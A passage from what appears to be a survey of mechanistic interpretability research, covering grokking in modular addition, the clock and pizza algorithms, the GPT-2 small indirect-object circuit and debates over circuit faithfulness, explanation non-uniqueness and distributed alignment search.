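Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before the jump in test accuracy. Restricted loss is the loss when they keep only the five frequencies in the scores, so it falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when they remove those frequencies, so it stays low while the network can rely on memorised answers.

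For about the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with ordinary training loss, so the network was memorising. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the network replaced its memorised answers with the general method, but training and test loss barely moved. Test loss fell sharply only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost what remained of the memorised solution.

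The likely cause is weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Memorising thousands of answers takes larger weights than adding on a few circles, so weight decay favours the general method. The networks did not grok without weight decay or another method of discouraging complicated solutions. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together.

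*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says that researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely for grokking. It also notes that they usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues had to know the five frequencies before they could track them, so their measures could not have served as a warning of this jump, though they explain it very well. They acknowledge that they can't predict when a jump will happen.

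The idea that memorising and generalising compete has led to new predictions, though. According to the same survey, Varma and colleagues used it in 2023 to predict "ungrokking", and their experiments confirmed the prediction. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it is trained further on too little data.

It is less clear why training settles on these particular frequencies. He and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, frequencies compete within each neuron, and which one comes to dominate depends on how large and how well aligned each was in the random starting weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis describes the weights as waves from the outset, so it can't explain why waves appear. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that a neuron trained on its own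 need not end up with a single frequency. This doesn't contradict the experiments, which used hundreds of neurons, but it does mean that training on this task doesn't automatically produce single-frequency neurons.

### The clock and the pizza

Universality is the least supported of Olah and colleagues' claims. Modular addition allows a better test of it because researchers can train many networks on the task and compare the whole algorithms they learn.

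In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. Networks with ordinary attention seemed to use the algorithm described above, which the team called the clock. When the team fixed the attention so that it always weighted both inputs equally, they found a different method.

In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies on the line from the centre to 2. The midpoint between 6 and 10 lies on the line from the centre to 8, which is opposite 2. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and every other pair with this sum also has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. The network can therefore find the answer from the line the midpoint is on, as if each answer had two opposite slices of a pizza. This requires absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons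 that cut off at zero, but the network never has to multiply its inputs.

The method has a characteristic weakness. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The score for a candidate is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The second factor is the clock's score, and the first shrinks to zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. Accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the errors occurred at particular values of *a* − *b*, as the pizza formula predicts, which is especially convincing evidence for it. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite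 on the others.

The team gradually changed how much of the attention was fixed and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two algorithms. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to use the clock. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task passed a strict test for circles, and others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

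Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute the distinction between clock and pizza in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They took a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the neurons by frequency and examined each group's inputs together. In both networks, these inputs formed a flat disc, as expected if the network adds the two points before the neurons act. They found the same in hundreds of networks they trained themselves, and concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

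This seems like good evidence that the two kinds of network begin in much the same way. But Zhong and colleagues had also measured differences in the outputs. They used a scale from 0 to 1, where a low value means that the network's score for the right answer depends heavily on *a* − *b*. The value was 0.17 for their pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network. Whether the two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail we count as part of an algorithm.

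McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a description that covers both. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which says, for example, that 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Either remainder alone would leave many candidates. Since 113 is prime, it can't be split up like this, but each circle still narrows down the answer. Frequency 14 leaves 17 and its close neighbours on that circle, such as 9 and 25, and other frequencies rule out the neighbours.

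The description also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this growth in networks of several designs. Their theorem implies that for modulus 113, four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of putting the right answer more than 0.4 ahead of every other answer.

### Other operations

The numbers 0 to 112 form what mathematicians call a group under addition modulo 113. So do the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalised the clock algorithm to all finite groups. The network assigns a matrix to each element, multiplies the matrices for *a* and *b*, and multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes *c*. If *c* is the correct answer, the product is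 the identity matrix, whose diagonal entries have the largest possible sum. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and this sum is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), twice the score above.

Chughtai and colleagues trained two kinds of network on seven groups and concluded that all the networks used this method. But most groups allow several families of matrices, just as modular addition allows several frequencies. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned different families, and different numbers of them. The team therefore found support for weak universality, in which networks share general principles, but not for strong universality, in which they share specific features and circuits.

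Stander and colleagues disputed even the shared method in 2024. They studied the same task and argued that neurons instead detect sets of rearrangements, such as all those that move object 1 to position 2. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, like the corners of a tetrahedron as it turns. This structure explains both teams' observations. It also explains why networks learn one family of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The common family needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

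### Do large networks converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed a bolder form of universality in 2024. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), they hypothesized that networks' internal states become more alike as the networks grow, even between those that process text and those that process images, which suggests that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

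To test this, researchers run two networks on matching inputs and check whether inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. Global scores use the whole pattern of similarities between inputs, while local scores compare only which inputs are nearest neighbours. Both can be too high by chance, especially for larger networks and when researchers search many layers for the best match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrected for this by measuring how high the scores go when inputs are paired at random. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the rise in global similarity with network size largely disappeared after this correction, but the rise in local similarity remained.

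*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It measured language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on a global similarity score, where 1 means a perfect match. Untrained models averaged 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so much of the similarity may come from the models' shared design.

The strong form of the hypothesis is in doubt but not refuted. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction itself can remove the global trend when researchers apply it to the best match over many layers, so they consider the question open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity between networks isn't enough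 to infer a single underlying reality.

Two networks could run the same algorithm for modular addition with no frequencies in common, and each frequency puts the numbers in a different order around a circle. The nearest neighbours of 17 are 9 and 25 on the circle for frequency 14, but 59 and 88 on the circle for frequency 35. A comparison of how the two networks arrange the numbers would find almost no similarity, so a low similarity score is weak evidence that two networks work differently.

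### Turning explanations into proofs

If researchers understand a network, they should be able to prove something about its accuracy without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, and copies what it attends to.

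A proof based on this explanation can treat many inputs as one case, but it has to assume the worst case wherever the explanation is incomplete. Trying all 16.8 million inputs took about 141 trillion arithmetic operations and gave the exact average accuracy, 99.92%. A proof that used part of the explanation needed about 34 million operations and guaranteed at least 95.3% accuracy. Proofs that used all of it needed only about 2 million, but the best of them guaranteed only 70.2%.

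The lost accuracy comes mainly from small irregularities in the weights. The errors they cause tend to cancel in practice, but this can't be assumed in a proof without a reason. When several matrices are applied in sequence, the worst-case error grows until the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why these errors cancel.

Wu and colleagues used proofs to compare the rival accounts of rearrangements. Proofs based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. They could get no useful guarantee from the account of Stander and colleagues. Many of the networks for which their own proof failed did not work the way their explanation described.

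They also repeated Stander and colleagues' supporting interventions on a network that could not have worked as that account described, and the results again seemed to support the account. The results of an intervention can therefore be consistent with a wrong explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. But the test is one-sided, since a poor guarantee may only mean that the proof was inefficient.

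The circles also appear in somewhat harder tasks. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a neuron that almost perfectly matches the predicted wave for frequency 11 in a network trained on a compositional arithmetic task. Extending the result to large language models is a much bigger step, and only looking inside one can settle how it adds. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a great deal of manual work, that a single circuit solved the whole task, and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on this one problem. They could also check their explanation against every possible question, and they knew from the mathematics of addition which patterns to look for. Most of what a language model does has no comparable mathematical description, and the model has far more layers in which errors from an incomplete explanation can build up.

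## How GPT-2 small works out which name comes next

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A person could do this without a formula by listing the names so far (Mary, John, John), crossing out any name that appears twice and giving the one that remains. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, investigated whether the model does something similar and traced most of the behaviour to 26 of its 144 attention heads.

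Mary is the indirect object of this sentence, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Each template has two versions, one in which the indirect object comes first, as above, and one in which it comes second, as in "When John and Mary".

They measured the model's preference by its logit difference. A logit is the score that the model gives a word before it converts scores into probabilities:

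logit difference = score for "Mary" − score for "John"

A logit difference of *d* makes "Mary" e^*d* times as likely as "John". The average difference over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name was more likely than the other in 99.3% of them. But the right name had an average probability of only 49%. Most of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names, which the logit difference doesn't measure.

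### Changing one connection at a time

In ordinary activation patching, every later component receives the changed activation, so an effect on the answer could have reached it by any route. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate one route, from a "sender" head to a "receiver", such as the query of a later head. Path patching needs a second sentence from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". Because no name repeats, nothing in this sentence indicates a right answer.

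1. Run the model on both sentences and save the activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the three-name sentence and hold every other head at its original output. Save what the receiver would now compute.
3. Run the original sentence once more, replace only the receiver's value with the saved one, and let everything after it respond as usual.

The fall in the logit difference shows how much the answer depends on that connection. The change can pass through feedforward layers on its way to the receiver, but not through other heads.

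The team began with the final scores as the receiver and looked for heads that affected them directly. Those heads then became the receivers, and the team worked backwards to the start of the sentence.

### From the repeated name to the answer

This is the circuit, in roughly the order the model computes it. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Group | Heads | Word at which they act | Main effect |
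|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Find the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Find the word after the first "John" and pass on a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
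| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | Copy the name they attend to |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | Mostly copy names when the name movers are missing |

The model detects the repetition in two ways. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend to "went", which they can find because the previous-token heads have marked it as the word after "John". Researchers already knew that induction heads help continue repeated sequences by raising the score for "B" when a text contains "A B" and later "A". Here their output instead signals that a name has appeared before, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how it does so.

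The S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") pick up this signal and change the name movers' queries. To find out what the signal contains, the team patched in outputs from sentences where it pointed to the wrong name, the wrong position or both. The results roughly fit a sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 if that part of the signal is right and −1 if it points to the other person. When only the position is reversed, the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, so the model now scored "John" higher. The heads therefore rely more on where the repeated name first appeared than on which name it was.

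The name movers give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. To check that they copy names in general, the team calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five words whose scores rose most, compared with under 20% for an average head. The negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the loss when the model would otherwise give a wrong word high probability.

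When the team removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Such self-repair can hide a component's importance. The team suspects that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The team counted eight heads as backups, using an arbitrary threshold of a 2% effect. Four of them behave much like ordinary name movers, but another mostly copies "John". The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the conference website gives the number of heads in the circuit as 28 instead of 26.

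### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on three-name sentences from the same template. This preserves what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, and removes what varies between them. F(*M*) is the whole model's average logit difference, and F(*C*) is the circuit's.

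Faithfulness requires F(*C*) to be close to F(*M*). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's 3.56.

But suppose a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough. A circuit containing just one would be perfectly faithful and would still leave out half of the explanation. The second test, completeness, therefore removes the same set of heads *K* from both the circuit and the model. For every choice of *K*, the incompleteness score should be small:

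|F(*C* without *K*) − F(*M* without *K*)|

Minimality tests whether a circuit contains unnecessary heads. For each head, there should be some set *K* of other heads such that removing the head along with *K* gives a clearly different result from removing *K* alone. For example, the circuit's logit difference was 1.01 with the other three S-inhibition heads removed, and removing head 8.10 as well lowered it to 0.24.

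Every head passed the minimality test, though some only narrowly. Two of the backup heads changed the result by just 0.04, about 1% of the model's logit difference. The circuit also looked complete when the team removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but it failed the completeness test when they searched for the most damaging sets. The worst incompleteness score was 3.09, nearly as large as the logit difference the circuit was supposed to explain. The most damaging sets mixed heads from several groups, and the team could not say what the circuit was missing.

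Faithfulness alone establishes little, as a comparison with a simpler circuit shows. The team left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others, leaving 13 heads. The gap between this circuit and the full model was only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. But removing heads at random soon showed that it was incomplete, because it lacked the full model's backup heads. Both circuits did about equally badly under the more determined search.

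The circuit also consists entirely of attention heads, and the feedforward layers kept running throughout these tests. When the team switched off every feedforward layer except the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so these layers must contribute something essential that the account doesn't describe.

The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. The team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before John hands something over, so that both names appeared twice. On these passages, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added text alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without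 knowing the circuit.

These mistakes may help test Harding's third condition, that a representation can be wrong, because the model makes them without researchers intervening. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", so their signal may point away from the right name. Researchers could patch in a correct signal and see whether the error disappears. Wang and colleagues left studying the circuit on these sentences to future work.

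### How the score depends on the ablation

The 87% figure also depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that define such a removal, or ablation, including whether to replace a head's whole output or only particular connections, whether to use zeros, averages or activations from another input, and whether to treat a head as part of the circuit at every word or only where it has a role. The seven earlier studies they compared each used a different combination.

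Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit under several of these combinations, and its scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. A negative score means that the circuit gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. A score above 100% means that the circuit gives the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the whole model does, so the parts left out must reduce that lead. Ablating individual connections at specific words gave a median well over 100%. They find this worrying because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at specific words but had tested it by ablating whole heads.

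The circuit's score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a score of 100%. Dividing sentence by sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Dividing first gives their circuit a substantially higher score.

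The scores also varied widely from sentence to sentence, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that extreme scores tend to occur where the full model gives the two answers nearly equal values. If the difference between those values is 0.02 in the full model and 0.5 in the circuit, the score is 2,500%, although the two differences are only 0.48 apart. This probably explains the most extreme scores, but it doesn't explain why the median shifts when researchers change the ablation.

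Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit may be correct only relative to a choice of ablation. They studied a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program rather than from training. One of its connections carries only the positions of the words, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, which suggests that the connection isn't part of the circuit, but replacing it with zeros destroys the position information, which suggests that it is. Both results are right, because the first test detects only information that varies between inputs. For GPT-2 small, Miller and colleagues recommend replacing activations with zeros if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and with averages if it should only explain how the model chooses between names.

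### Other sentences and stricter tests

A circuit can match the model well on average and still fail on some sentences. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) compared the predictions of circuit and model on a million random pairs of inputs. For this task, the worst disagreement was more than 5 standard deviations above the average. The largest of a million values from an ordinary bell curve would also be almost 5 standard deviations above the average, so this figure alone is little cause for concern. It is more useful to know that the worst disagreements were much smaller for another GPT-2 small circuit, which completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

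*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned the idea of a circuit into three statistical tests. First, the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. Second, the model's performance without the circuit should be unrelated to its performance with it. Third, every connection in the circuit should be necessary. Two circuits that programmers had built into small transformers passed all three tests, but the name circuit failed them all. About 20% of its connections could be removed with little effect.

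The first test is very strict, since a circuit that achieved 99% of the model's score on every sentence would fail it. Shi and colleagues also ran an easier test, comparing the name circuit with random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. The name circuit was usually more faithful, presumably because most of the random circuits lacked some essential connection. The name circuit is therefore far from arbitrary, even if it is neither complete nor as small as it could be.

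Changing the order of the names seems to change the mechanism itself. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence. In GPT-2 small, these circuits fell into two clear clusters, one for each order of the names, while the 15 wordings made little difference. The wording mattered more in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size.

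Head 9.9 copied the name in both clusters but received very different signals. When the indirect object came second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the indirect object came first, the model relied on vaguer cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive. But the clustering doesn't depend on the descriptions, and it means that averaging over both orders mixes two somewhat different mechanisms.

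### How much discovered circuits vary

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit largely by hand. Most later studies use automatic methods that estimate the importance of every connection at once. The estimates are based on how much each connection's activation changes between two inputs and how sensitive the output is to that change. Researchers compare the resulting circuits by their overlap, which is the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one.

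*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that these circuits change with a new sample of sentences and are less stable in larger models. Wu and colleagues reduced this instability with a better estimate of importance, but rewording the sentences still changed the circuits. When they tested GPT-2 small on matching verbs to subjects, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common. In one case, they patched a circuit to encourage plural verbs, using what they had found on another sentence, and made singular verbs more likely instead. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase the task in endless ways.

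The choice of units also affects how much of a circuit is shared across examples. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks in five newer models and built each task's circuit from the components that were important in at least half of the examples. This shared circuit typically covered 88.6% of the circuit for a single example when the units were attention heads and whole feedforward layers, compared with 3.9% when they were individual neurons.

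But circuits made of larger units were hardly specific to a task. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points, although removing the name task's neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy. The choice of method also made a surprising difference. Circuits that two automatic methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that one of these methods found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

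Different tasks are likely to share some heads, because several heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit do general work such as finding repeated words. Li and Subramani cite an earlier study of the larger GPT-2 medium, in which a task about coloured objects used 78% of the same heads as the name task. But shared heads alone don't show that two tasks use the same algorithm, since the model may need some components for almost everything it does.

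Unstable circuits may also be good enough for changing a model's behaviour, though not for learning which connections produce it. *CircuitSteer* (2026) found circuits in Google's Gemma-2-2B from two samples of data. The overlap between their connections was only 0.58 for one behaviour and 0.77 for another, but the steering directions derived from them were nearly the same, with similarities of 0.97 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 means identical.

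### A common benchmark and the scope of a circuit claim

With so many choices open, a new method for finding circuits could look better simply because its inventors tested it differently. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with four tasks and five models. One track compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the bracketed sum in the earlier arithmetic example.

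In the first track, researchers submit circuits of several sizes, or a ranking of components. The benchmark combines the faithfulness scores across sizes, so researchers can't win by picking the one size at which their method scores best. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used the benchmark, combining several methods and discarding components whose contribution was unstable both helped. This suggests that some of the variation between circuits is noise that better methods can remove.

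Mueller and colleagues say the benchmark increased their confidence in the field's progress, and it does make comparisons between methods fairer. But if the ablation partly defines the task, as Miller and colleagues argue, then researchers who share a scoring rule are all answering the same question, which may not be the best one.

A circuit claim applies to one behaviour of one model, on one distribution of prompts and under one method of ablation. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small's preference between two names, using prompts built from 15 templates with the names in two orders. They got the 87% figure by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over three-name sentences, while leaving the feedforward layers running.

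The claims about some individual heads have broader support. On sequences of random tokens, both previous-token heads, two of the three duplicate-token heads and two of the four induction heads behaved as their names suggest. The copying test for the name movers used their weights directly. These results would hold even if researchers changed which heads they included in the circuit.

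## When several explanations fit the same network

Wang and colleagues' score for their circuit depended on how they removed the rest of GPT-2 small. Even if researchers agreed on one way to remove it, two different circuits might both score well. Nobody can check every candidate, because the model's 144 attention heads alone allow more than 10⁴³ combinations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate.

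Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own, kept those that got every answer right, and then looked for a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to match each neuron's activations. In the algorithm-first search, they wrote down a way to compute XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They counted an assignment of values to neurons as perfect if swapping activations between inputs always gave the output expected from the algorithm.

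The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each. The algorithm-first search covered only two algorithms, both of which fitted the same network, and found 159 perfect placements. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

The explanations were therefore not unique in four ways: several circuits reproduced the behaviour, a single circuit had several interpretations, several algorithms passed the swapping test, and a single algorithm could be located in several places in the network.

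### One neuron read as two gates

A circuit from another XOR network of the same size shows how a single neuron can have two interpretations. To treat a neuron as a gate, one has to choose a threshold and count activations above it as 1. Two thresholds work for the first neuron in this circuit:

| Inputs | Above −0.003? | Above 0.321? |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Yes | Yes |
| One 0, one 1 | Yes | No |
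| Both 1 | No | No |
| Matching gate | NAND ("not both") | NOR ("neither") |

The second neuron also has two workable thresholds, 0.230 for NAND and 0.693 for NOR. XOR is 1 when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0, so one can interpret either neuron as the NAND gate and the other as the NOR gate. Further choices in later layers bring the circuit's total to 24 interpretations.

The thresholds also show that each neuron has at least three levels of activation, and that its activation falls as more inputs are switched on. Describing each neuron as counting the inputs would cover both readings, but the search allowed only variables with two values, so some of the ambiguity comes from that restriction.

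The counts also include some explanations that hardly differ. In the same network, the algorithm-first search accepted both "not both, and at least one" and "neither both nor none", which are the same rule with the labels 0 and 1 swapped on the intermediate values. But relabelling can't explain all of the ambiguity, because the search could place "at least one" in either of two neurons even when the formula was fixed.

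As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. But networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A large model that has to learn many tasks might therefore be less ambiguous than these toy networks suggest.

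The team also tried a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. Those layers were again only three neurons wide, so this is weak evidence about large models.

### Distributed alignment search

These searches assume that each variable has neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a method for finding variables that are spread over shared neurons. They illustrate the problem with a network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden neurons compute

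*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

and the network answers yes if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8. For the input (0, 1), the hidden state is (−0.34, 0.94). Suppose we want the network to behave as if the first input were 1. We could copy *h*₁ from the input (1, 1), whose hidden state is (0.60, 1.28). This gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network still answers no. The swap fails because each neuron mixes both inputs.

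The first input does have its own direction, *R* = (0.94, 0.34). The reading along it is 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. Distributed alignment search swaps only this reading:

*b* becomes *b* + *R*ᵀ(*Rs* − *Rb*)

Here *b* is the state being edited and *s* is the source state. *Rb* and *Rs* are their readings, and *R*ᵀ turns the difference between the readings back into a change in the activations. The edit adds (0.94, 0.34) to *b*, which gives (0.60, 1.28). The total is now 1.88, and the network outputs yes. If a variable needs several directions, *R* has a row for each, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another.

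In this small network, researchers can work out *R* from the weights. In a larger one, a training program has to learn it. The researcher proposes an algorithm and calculates what it would output after each swap. The program then adjusts *R*, keeping the network's weights fixed, to make the network's outputs match. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which they do match.

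Geiger and colleagues tested explanations of two networks, and both explanations scored 100%. The first network takes two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are either both equal or both unequal. The second is a language model trained to judge, for example, whether "dog" entails "mammal". Part of the language model seemed to represent entailment but turned out to contain separate representations of the two words, so the perfect score had not settled what the model encoded.

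### The dispute over illusory directions

The program looks for any direction that produces the right answers, so it might find one the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen in a network that copies a number *x*. Its three hidden units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

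Suppose we edit the state for *x* = 1, which is (1, 0, 1), using the state for *x* = 5, which is (5, 0, 5). We swap along a direction that combines the first two units equally and ignores the third. The edited state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped the third unit. The first unit, which doesn't affect the output, supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the normally inactive second unit passes it to the output. No input produces the state (3, 2, 1).

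Makelov and colleagues think the same thing happens in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to find directions for the order of the names in the indirect-object task. They searched the residual stream after layer 8 and the neurons of that layer's feedforward network, which Wang and colleagues had not found to matter. This network has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output.

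| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons in the layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means that, on average, the model now prefers the wrong name. The direction in the neurons lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, as it should if it works like the one in the three-unit network.

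Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, got similar accuracies but reject the word "illusion". They regard an accuracy of 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this job, so one that moves the model nearly halfway to the other name is significant even if it can't flip the answer alone. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction might encode only "give the other answer".

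The main technical objection is that a good direction can fail the test for illusions. In the three-unit network, the third unit is the obvious right direction, but it too has a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues calculate that without this part, the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5. They leave the direction at its reduced length. Scaling it back to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, gives 5 again, but the suspect direction then gives 5 as well, because both directions reduce to the same one. So the test can't distinguish the good direction from the suspect one in this network, and the wider objection still holds.

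Makelov and colleagues consider the swap of the whole layer better evidence, because it changes the connected and disconnected parts together, as a different input would. That swap didn't push the model towards the wrong name at all, so the layer probably doesn't carry the order of the names in ordinary use, unless two parts of it do so and cancel out, which they consider unlikely. The direction is real in the sense that researchers can influence the model through it, but it would be a mistake to cite it as the reason for the model's normal answers.

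### Maps that can fit any network

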